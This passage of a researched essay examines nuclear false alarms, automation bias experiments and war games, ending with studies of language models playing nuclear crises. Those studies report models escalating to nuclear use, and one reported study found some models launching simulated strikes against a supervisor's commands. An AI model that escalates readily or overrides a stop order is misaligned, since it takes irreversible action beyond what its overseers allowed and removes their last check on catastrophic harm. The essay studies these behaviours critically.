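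In the better-supported account, Petrov then telephoned his superiors and said the alarm was false. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says instead that he "decided not to report this to his superiors". Podvig says that the computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically, so Petrov could not have kept it secret. His superiors already had the alarm and needed his judgment of it. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled knowing that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake if I had made one".

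That decision took courage. According to Podvig, the system's designers were proud that computers rather than people assessed the data. The political situation also gave Petrov little reason to doubt the alarm. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension over new American missiles in Europe and an approaching NATO exercise. Papers published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that Soviet leaders feared, to varying degrees, that the West would use such an exercise to hide a first strike.

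It is less clear how close the alarm came to causing a launch. The encyclopedia entry *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Blair's view that top leaders, told of an attack and given a couple of minutes, would have decided to retaliate. Podvig counts at least three levels of command between Petrov and that decision. He also argues that Soviet forces were organized to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching, so even a warning believed at every level would have led only to a preliminary command that readied them to retaliate.

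Podvig's argument is stronger on procedure, since a frightened leader cannot easily use a launch plan that his forces have not prepared. He is less convincing when he says that someone higher up would certainly have recognized the alarm as false. Commanders who feared a surprise attack might have believed it, and in 1980 American officers kept up an alert they knew was mistaken. Petrov probably prevented a dangerous rise in Soviet readiness, but the evidence does not establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

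### The rocket Norway had announced

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar crews. On their screens, the rocket looked like a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could begin a larger attack if its warhead exploded high above Russia and blinded the radars.

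Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. If so, this alarm went higher than any of the American ones, which officers stopped before they reached the president. Within minutes, radar tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Relations with the United States were fairly good, and nothing else suggested an attack. Yeltsin's remark does not show that he considered launching, and he may have exaggerated the episode. No Russian record of what was said during the alarm is public.

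### What gave people grounds for doubt

**A second sensor** gave officers their strongest reason to doubt the alarms in the American cases. In November 1979 and June 1980, the error lay between NORAD's computers and the screens, and officers could check data that had not passed through those computers. That check would have helped less if the fault had coincided with a real launch. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these alarms, warned that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time. The March 1980 exercise came less than three months before the chip failed. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have confirmed that missiles had left Soviet territory, and the screens would have been wrong only about their number and direction.

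The size of the reported attack mattered most to Petrov. Suppose only one real attack in a hundred would begin with five missiles, while false alarms are usually that small. In the earlier Bayesian example, this would lower the chance that a crisis alarm was real from 91% to 9%, as much as if radar had detected nothing. But this reasoning applies only to a country that would need a large first strike. A few missiles could be a decapitation attack, or all that a small nuclear power could launch.

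Political context gave people good reason to doubt the alarms in 1960 and 1995, but little reason in 1983. It is the least dependable of these grounds for doubt because it disappears in a crisis.

A few more minutes gave people evidence that they could not have got by thinking about the original alarm. In October 1979 the duty officer could wait until the missile should have landed, and in 1995 the radar crews could watch which way the rocket went.

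Knowing the system's faults helped Petrov, but Strategic Air Command still alerted its bombers on June 6, 1980, despite an almost identical false alarm three days earlier. An officer with reason to doubt an alarm also needs permission to act on that doubt.

### Patriot, Vincennes and Minab

In conventional war, crews with similar reasons to doubt an alarm have fired anyway. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the returning jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The Tornado's identification signal was apparently not working, and the battery lacked good contact with its headquarters. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had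 spent little time on false alarms. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed if the crew had waited.

On April 2 another Patriot unit killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after radars falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

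According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group, allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the main campaign, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had misclassified one flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, almost one for each real missile. Crews who had trained mainly against simulated attacks would have had little sense of that ratio.

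On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain fired about seven minutes after the plane took off. The navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Crew members, who were fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending and had sent a military signal. This was almost the reverse of trusting a computer too much, which the case is often used to illustrate.

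The investigators thought stress had led the Vincennes crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. The displays made this worse because the large screens did not show altitude, so the captain depended on what his operators called out. The captain of a nearby American frigate later wrote that he had judged the same plane not to be a threat. If the Vincennes crew had used the machine's data better, their captain would have had a reason to hold fire.

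On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials reported well over a hundred deaths, most of them children. In March, journalists citing officials familiar with a preliminary American inquiry reported that US forces had hit the school because of outdated target data. The building had once belonged to a neighboring naval base. The American military was using AI tools to process targets in the campaign, and some commentators blamed them for the strike, but the press reports did not establish that AI had selected or checked this target.

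If the preliminary account is right, the error was in a database, and either a person or a program could have passed it on. No alarm required an answer within minutes. Someone comparing the entry with recent images could have found the school, so we can learn more from the case about how carefully people check a target list than about whether they can resist a machine. It would be evidence about AI only if investigators showed that software had put the building on the list, or had sped up the work so much that nobody checked.

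The Patriot crews had much less protection against a mistake than NORAD's nuclear warning officers did. One false classification could lead to a launch within a minute, and the crews might have died if they waited. The NORAD officers had independent data and other command centers to call, and a nuclear launch required several more decisions. A nuclear system that gave its operators one combined display, a minute to respond and an automatic mode would put them in the Patriot crews' position.

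### How much five safe endings can prove

The American record is unbroken, as Chambers and colleagues note, but it is weak statistical evidence. If leaders would launch after 45% of alarms as serious as the five in the first table, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of all five ending safely. Including the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted lowers the launch rate that gives this chance to about 2% per alarm. At the rate of alarms in those eighteen months, even 2% would mean about two mistaken launches a year, which nobody believes. Most of the 147 were minor, so the officers' success with them is little evidence of how they would handle a screen showing 2,020 missiles.

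The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, the war would have destroyed much of the evidence and killed many of the people who might have studied it. Historians were therefore likely to find only alarms that ended safely, whether the danger was small or large. A less destructive mistake would have left survivors and records, so the absence of one is some evidence that the danger was lower.

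Secrecy distorts the sample further. A country that handled its alarms badly would have good reason to keep its files closed. The November 1979 alarm became famous because it leaked. The American files on these years are unusually open, though censors removed large parts of Brown's memos. Podvig says that Soviet false alarms happened all the time, but there is no Soviet equivalent of the senators' count, and almost nothing is public about alarms in China, India or Pakistan.

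All of these alarms were false, so an officer who rejected every warning without looking at it would have the same perfect record as one with excellent judgment. The cases therefore can't show whether the officers' doubts would have weakened deterrence by leading them to dismiss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater worried about this in 1980, when they asked whether the controllers could have dealt with an attack that began with stray data on the screens.

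All of this evidence is about whether people reject a warning. None of the American alarms the senators counted led to a missile attack conference, where the president would have heard his options. There is no public evidence that anyone offered Yeltsin a choice of strikes.

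## Experiments on automated threats, machine advice and launch decisions

In an experiment, researchers can randomly vary one detail, such as the software or the list of options, and see whether people choose differently. They can't do this with a past event like the alarm of June 1980. But the people in the experiments are volunteers who know that no missile is coming.

### Britons facing a Russian launch computer

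Schwartz and Horowitz used this method to test Schelling's idea that leaders make a threat more believable by restricting their own choices. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read a vague version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces or send strike aircraft against them, but does not mention nuclear weapons.

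Members of the public were then randomly assigned to read one of two explicit threats. In both, Russia threatens to immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses that line. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch, while in the other an AI system launches as soon as Russian sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would fire and said whether Britain should intervene anyway.

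Explicit threats of either kind had a clear effect. In the first study, the share who thought a launch more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague threat to 56% after an explicit one, and support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54% to 45%. The table gives the further effect of automation, compared with an explicit threat in which Putin controls the launch.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
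|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Text states who makes the final decision | Yes | No | No |
| Perceived chance that Russia fires if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | About 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

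The two public studies differ in one sentence. In 2023, the automated version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought this wording was strong because the designers of a real system might include an override, so they cut it for the second study. They also cut the matching sentence about Putin from the other version.

The effect on belief persisted after the wording was cut. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports an effect of "over 13 percentage points" in a sample of more than 1,000 Britons. That sample size matches the second study, so the figure probably comes from that study and the effect probably did not shrink. The effect on willingness to intervene was in the same direction as before but was no longer statistically significant. It may have weakened, or the estimate may only have been less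 precise. The second study also took place five months later with different participants, so the change in wording may not explain any difference between the studies.

The second study's text still described an automatic launch but no longer stressed that no human would make the final decision, so the study did not test a machine with a human override. To measure how much an override reduces the threat's credibility, researchers would have to tell some respondents that a Russian officer could stop the computer.

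### The fear of accidents

The public's fear of accidents makes these results harder to interpret. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying makes an attack less likely. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of an attack by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. By those averages, staying out of Estonia would reduce the risk to Britain no more when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did.

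Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might still encourage people to back down. That could be true if people respond to the overall danger instead of comparing the risk of a launch after NATO intervenes with the risk of a mistaken launch. But if they compare the two, an override could strengthen a threat. Suppose an override lowered the perceived chance of a launch after NATO intervened by 5 percentage points and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by 10. Complying would then reduce the danger by 5 points more than before, so the target would have more reason to comply.

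### What the members of Parliament did

The MPs read all three versions, with the two explicit threats in random order. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% when Putin controlled the launch and 39.1% when the computer did, which is nearly the same. Yet the share who would cross the line was about 9 percentage points lower in the automated case, a difference of ten or eleven people in a sample of 117. On the original seven-point scale, the average answer differed by only 0.18 points.

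Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the study tested. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and so acted cautiously. Or they may have thought a launch computer would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. If the second explanation is right, automation works through the target's domestic politics, and the leader making the threat could benefit without being any more credible than before.

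MPs and the public responded differently, which is a reason not to treat survey volunteers as stand-ins for leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public almost always reacted in the same direction and usually to a similar degree. Nuclear questions seem to be an exception. MPs were also much more skeptical than the public that Putin would carry out an explicit threat at all.

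In both explicit versions, respondents were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated version they were also told that the system was switched on. A real government would have to consider whether Russia was bluffing. If it thought there was a 50% chance that the system was real, a 12-point effect might fall to about 6 points.

The experiment also concerns a threat to use at least one weapon in support of an invasion. Schwartz and Horowitz chose a small launch because a massive one might not be believable. Lowther and McGiffin argue for an American dead hand that would retaliate after an attack on the United States, and an enemy already has more reason to expect that retaliation. Automation might therefore add less to the credibility of that threat, or it might add more if the enemy hoped to kill the president first.

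### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher on nuclear disarmament, built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the president's code card. The participant plays the president, hears an alarm and follows an officer to a secure room, where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. Salisbury CND, a British disarmament group, reports in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* that Strategic Command warns the player that after the deadline "we will lose our entire ICBM force".

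The player then sees three recommended attacks, the smallest of which would cause an estimated 5 to 15 million casualties. The list includes no small reply, such as a single low-yield warhead or a conventional strike.

*The Nuclear Biscuit*, the project page at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS), says that Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. In ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, a reprint of a newspaper article from that December, Kütt said that the great majority so far had picked one of the three attacks and that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a later interview with Weiner, gives a lower figure of two-thirds of participants launching, even when warned that the alarm might be false.

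If a third of the players did not launch, that is more than "very few". The two statements may cover different groups of participants, or Weiner and Kütt may have classed some responses, such as letting the clock run out, differently. Counting the choices in the records would settle this. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and said, with public release set for December 2025.

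On either account, most people who wore the headset launched. Princeton SGS describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations, and says the results cast doubt on how rationally a president would act during an incoming strike. But launching can be rational. By the threshold worked out earlier, a player who is almost sure the attack is real and thinks waiting would do great harm has reason to launch. Better evidence of irrationality would be that players launched as often after a doubtful warning as after a well-confirmed one.

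The script is also biased toward launching because it presents the loss of the silo missiles as the deadline. Chambers and colleagues advised against this kind of pressure. Weiner observed that players focused on protecting military assets rather than on human survival, but the briefing had presented those assets as what they were about to lose.

Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, was the project's main funder, and the designers showed the simulation to members of Congress. They built it to impress on people how difficult the decision is, so they had a reason to make the time pressure vivid, though the simulation can still yield good data. A second team with different sponsors could check the result by running the scenario with a calmer briefing and a wider range of replies.

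### When "don't launch" is on the list

Weiner also tested the effect of the list of options more directly, in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some people chose among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people chose not to launch when the list included that option. The increase came from people who would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths.

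Some of those who order the smallest attack may therefore be looking for a way not to attack. Weiner thinks people in a crisis don't have the presence of mind to ask for an option nobody has offered. Another explanation is that survey respondents are used to picking from the answers in front of them. A president has more standing than a survey volunteer to reject all the options, so the effect on a president could be smaller.

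Adding a larger strike to the options can push people the other way. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and his colleagues built on a 2017 study by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. In that study, about 56% of Americans preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to a ground war that would kill 20,000 American troops. About 48% preferred the strike when it would kill two million civilians.

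Slovic's group let people choose between no strike, the strike that killed 100,000 and the one that killed two million. More people now chose the smaller bomb, including many who had rejected nuclear use when offered only one bomb. Marketers call this the decoy effect, in which an unattractive product makes a similar one look like a good deal. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025) call it the "better bomb effect" in *To ‘use or not to use’ nuclear weapons?*. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which comparing strikes raised support for using one of them.

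This is the best experimental support for the old objection that limited options make nuclear war easier to start. It does not settle whether planners should provide such options, because without them, people who choose the smaller strike might have held fire or ordered the full attack. The invented numbers below, for 100 leaders who all face a false alarm, show why that matters.

| Options offered | Hold fire | Smaller strike | Full attack |
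|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire or full attack | 60 | – | 40 |
| Hold fire, smaller strike or full attack | 40 | 45 | 15 |

With the smaller strike on the list, 60 leaders start a nuclear war by mistake instead of 40, but only 15 begin with the full attack. The longer list would lead to fewer full wars overall if less than about 56% of the smaller strikes grew into full wars, and to more if the share were higher. An experiment on choices can provide the numbers in the table but cannot measure how often smaller strikes escalate.

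*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, proposes listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options and in the same format. It would also add non-nuclear replies and ways to signal restraint. Printing "pause and verify" may help partly by showing the president that advisers consider it a respectable choice, which makes it easier to resist a commander who wants a quick answer.

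### Advice from a machine

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the broadest test of how people treat military advice from AI. They asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI system, to see when people would change their own answer to match the advice.

People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overrate their competence. If warning officers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to a new AI tool could make them more likely to accept its mistakes than no training would.

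Identifying an aircraft in a survey takes little effort, and nobody dies if the answer is wrong. Older experiments on flying resemble work in a warning center more closely, because participants had instruments they could check. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored a simulated cockpit with or without a computer aid. They knew that the instruments were always right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the problems it failed to report, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

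In an equivalent nuclear case, the software would report an attack while a working radar detected nothing. A two-in-three chance that officers would believe the software is far higher than the one in five assumed in the earlier calculations. But the students had no professional training and no reason to suspect a trap. NORAD's officers rejected similar on-screen warnings within minutes in 1979 and 1980.

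Professional training does not fully protect people from trusting a false alarm. Mosier and colleagues showed experienced airline pilots in a flight simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, although the other signs of a fire were missing. Many later remembered a supporting sign that had not appeared. An officer with a similar false memory would tell the next person in the chain that two sources agreed, removing that person's best reason to doubt the alarm.

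In a further study of students by Skitka, Mosier and others in 2000, two people watching the instruments together followed the computer's wrong advice as often as one person alone. That counts against assuming that a second official would catch a machine's mistake. Training about automation bias made people follow wrong advice less often, but did not help them notice problems that the computer had missed. The first effect is encouraging for false alarms, where the error that matters is following wrong advice.

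These experiments used simple aids whose recommendations people could check against a dial. A modern AI model can also give reasons, and the cockpit studies don't show whether fluent reasons would make officers more or less careful. The European Leadership Network (2026) has begun to look at nuclear decisions of this kind. It held a workshop on how human and machine bias affect each other, where participants, including military advisers, used a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs.

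### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies both the source of the advice and the available responses. A researcher could do so by having four groups of people play a president facing the same alarm. Two groups would get an assessment from an AI system, and two would get an identically worded one from an officer. In each pair, one group could only hold fire or launch the main attack, while the other could also order a smaller response.

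Every list of options should include holding fire, or Weiner's effect would distort the comparison. Some alarms should be real and others false, with a clue to the false ones, such as a radar that detects nothing. The AI system and the officer should make the same mistakes, so that any difference in the players' choices comes from who gave the advice. The experiment should measure how much more often players launch after a real attack than after a false alarm. A tool that made them hold fire equally often in both cases would have made them more cautious without improving their judgment.

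The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 67% of players launch on an officer's advice. Detecting a change of ten points when the advice comes from AI would take about 740 people across the four groups. It would take about 3,000 to find out whether AI advice matters ten points more when a smaller response is available. (Both figures assume an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.)

An online survey can recruit a large sample of the public, but not of former officials or retired warning officers. Researchers could get more data from a small group by having each person judge several alarms, as Schwartz and Horowitz did when they showed the MPs every version of the threat. But people who see eight alarms in an afternoon learn to expect mistakes, so researchers should report responses to the first alarm separately.

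## War games with officials, experts and language models

Most of those experiments ended once a participant had chosen. In a war game, an opponent responds and the first side has to decide again, so the game can show whether a limited strike grows into a larger war. Players usually work in teams and have to persuade their teammates before acting. Umpires or a computer determine the result of each move.

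The drawback is that organizers lose control over what the players face. Two games that start from the same briefing can diverge on the first move, leaving the players with different problems. A large game may occupy senior people for days, so organizers rarely run one often enough to estimate how often a given event occurs. The outcome may also depend on who plays the enemy.

### Officials who tried a limited strike

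In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a secret war game called Proud Prophet. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who took part, described it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). By his account, the American team tried limited nuclear strikes meant to persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet team took them as an attack on the nation and answered with an enormous salvo. The Americans replied in kind, and half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

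The Pentagon released a report on Proud Prophet in 2012 with large parts blacked out, so the account of how the game escalated still comes mostly from Bracken. Americans played the Soviet team, and they may have acted on American ideas about Soviet behavior. The result fits General Meyer's fear that Moscow would not recognize a limited strike as limited. But when a limited strike escalates in a single trial, the true rate of escalation could still be as low as about 5%. The game therefore can't show whether the rate is above or below about 56%, the point at which a smaller option stopped reducing the number of full wars in the earlier example.

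Fred Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020) describes a war game that two groups of US officials played near the end of Barack Obama's presidency. In the scenario, Russia invaded a Baltic country, began losing ground to NATO, and fired a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO's forces. The deputies, who are the second-ranking officials of their departments, chose to keep fighting with conventional forces and to isolate Russia diplomatically. The cabinet-level group thought allies would lose faith in the United States unless it responded with a nuclear weapon. Its members had trouble choosing a target because a strike on Russian soil might provoke one on American soil. They settled on Belarus, which had played no part in the invasion.

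Both groups ordered a smaller response but differed over whether it should be nuclear. They faced the same attack, so the difference came from the people in the room. Neither group had to decide within minutes or wonder whether the attack was real, so the game provides no evidence about whether they would have rejected a warning. Kaplan's account also deals mainly with the choice of a reply and includes little about how Russia would have answered it.

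Older records suggest that officials are usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in war games. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that senior players tended to avoid using them.

### Teams with a way into the enemy's command system

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer came closer to an experiment in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They had 580 people play a crisis in small teams. Some teams held a secret cyber exploit that could disable the other side's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and some learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable to such an exploit.

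In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the teams that held an exploit chose a nuclear attack. If teams had about five players and the four conditions were equally common, each condition had about thirty teams, so these percentages represent roughly three to six teams per condition. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a technical advantage can make an attack attractive. A team that thinks it has disabled the enemy's command system may expect little retaliation, perhaps wrongly.

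Knowing about a weakness in their own system encouraged some teams to automate their launch procedures or predelegate authority, but it did not push teams into firing first. The players who automated or predelegated gave up part of their ability to refuse a launch because they feared losing the ability to order one, much as Soviet leaders did when they built Perimeter.

### The first language models at the table

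Researchers can run many more games if software plays them. For this they have mostly used large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which are trained on huge amounts of text.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models of that time run eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. The models could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and in scenarios that began without a conflict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. They cite a 2021 study of older war games by John Emery, which found that games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Emery's explanation was that abstract games don't make players feel the weight of a decision.

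*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with teams drawn from 214 national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed more with the details of the scenario. When a model had to simulate a team's discussion, its imaginary players showed a "farcical harmony", without the disagreement that is one of the main reasons for playing a war game. The game offered no nuclear options.

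The problem persisted in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Such disobedience would matter most in a system that could launch real weapons, where a person's order to stop might be the last override left.

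### Payne's 21 crises

The most extensive nuclear game between models is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In nine games, the players knew only that play would end by turn 40. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

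On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words. These ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

| Model | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above | Games in which it reached a strategic nuclear threat or above | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
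|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games (95%). That figure may be slightly too high, because he counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of the higher ones are only threats to attack cities. In three games, players made such threats before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. If nobody fired one later in those games, the count would fall to 17 of 21 (81%).

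Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. According to the figures in Payne's appendix, players acted at this level 28 times before the last turn of a game and at most 42 times on the last turn. That is at most 70 of about 650 choices, or about one in nine.

### How often the models stepped down

Payne's list included eight ways to concede, and no player used any of them. The mildest action players took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times, or in about 7% of their decisions.

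Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after any nuclear-level move, including a warning. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) presents that figure as the response to nuclear use, but the rate was lower after moves at the level of tactical use and above. Payne reports that rate as 18% in his main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in the appendix. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 4% to 33%.

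These percentages don't measure smaller responses directly. A player that keeps fighting with conventional forces after suffering a nuclear strike has stayed at the same level, so it has not de-escalated, but it has made the same choice as Obama's deputies. In one game, GPT-5.2 was still only issuing nuclear warnings on a turn when Claude was using nuclear weapons. Payne has put his results online, so somebody could count how often a player answered a nuclear strike with a smaller response.

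The models limited their own attacks. Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never chose to destroy them. When GPT-5.2 was about to lose a game, it ordered several strikes "strictly limited to military targets" in the disputed territory. Gemini was the only player to choose all-out nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 chose a limited attack, but the game's accident rule turned it into an all-out one. Whenever a player took a nuclear-level action, the computer had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, to represent accidents and disobedience. This rule produced two of the three all-out attacks in the tournament, and a critical forum post took its title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, from that result. Accidents in Payne's game could only make an attack larger, whereas in a real war an order might also fail to arrive, or a crew might refuse it.

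The computer imposed an accident in 86% of the games, but press coverage sometimes blamed the models for these accidents. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, misreports the figure as the share of games in which the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

### Rules that reward escalation

Payne's scoring helps to explain why no model conceded. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who held back while the other escalated therefore automatically lost territory. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all. Payne takes this as support for Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage, but he had already built that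 idea into the game through his scoring rule.

Other rules also encouraged nuclear use. A threat to attack cities gained its full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded players for using one. The game also ended as soon as one side won, so a player who lost to a nuclear attack had no turn left to fire its surviving weapons. Such retaliation is what real leaders fear most when they consider attacking first.

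The briefings were alarming too. One told players that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failing to act meant "certain destruction". In one game with this briefing, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, because the intelligence had significant gaps and acting on it might itself cause a war. In another, Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. These are single games, but Claude's opening move is the closest any player in the tournament came to rejecting a warning.

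Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of six cases (17%) in open-ended games and all eight (100%) in games with a deadline. If the cases were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, but they are not entirely independent because GPT-5.2 played itself in one open-ended game. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, since the games with deadlines also had different stakes, including the fall of the player's government.

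### GPT-5.2 in three studies

Two later studies replaced the long game with a single decision. They included GPT-5.2, so comparing its choices with those in the long game can show how much the set-up matters.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional nation on the last move of a board game. The other nation had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and did not mention civilians. The models could also choose a conventional attack. In one version, the nation was far enough ahead to win without launching, but GPT-5.2 still launched in all 30 English-language runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

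*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 76 crisis scenarios in which a real nuclear-armed state had to act. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote the scenarios. The models chose among no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, and a nuclear threat or attack. They gave about 380,000 answers, including answers to further questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose a nuclear attack less than 2% of the time and a nuclear threat 8% to 22% of the time.

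| Study | Set-up | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | Up to 40 turns; escalation gains territory | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 12 to 20 turns; escalation gains territory | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | One move; no retaliation possible | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One answer; no score | Under 2% of answers |

The rows measure different things, and a long game gives a player more chances to use a nuclear weapon than a single question does. Even so, the last two rows differ too much to call GPT-5.2 simply aggressive or restrained, since it launched when the rules made launching the winning move but almost never did when there was nothing to win.

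Smaller changes also affected how often models chose nuclear options. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or attack about 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy between the countries rather than bias.

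### From a player's move to an adviser's

None of these rates measures the chance that a military AI system would recommend a launch. Payne had his models play heads of state and rewarded them for gaining territory. Touchent presented the decision as a board game, partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. An officer might get the same refusals. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and tools, and probably a different model. Developers have already released successors to the models in Payne's tournament, as he expected.

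The studies give good reason to worry that language models answer inconsistently. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers matched on just 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five. An officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation, but if three officers each ask once, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them will. Showing users all five answers side by side could help, because any disagreement would give them a reason to doubt the advice.

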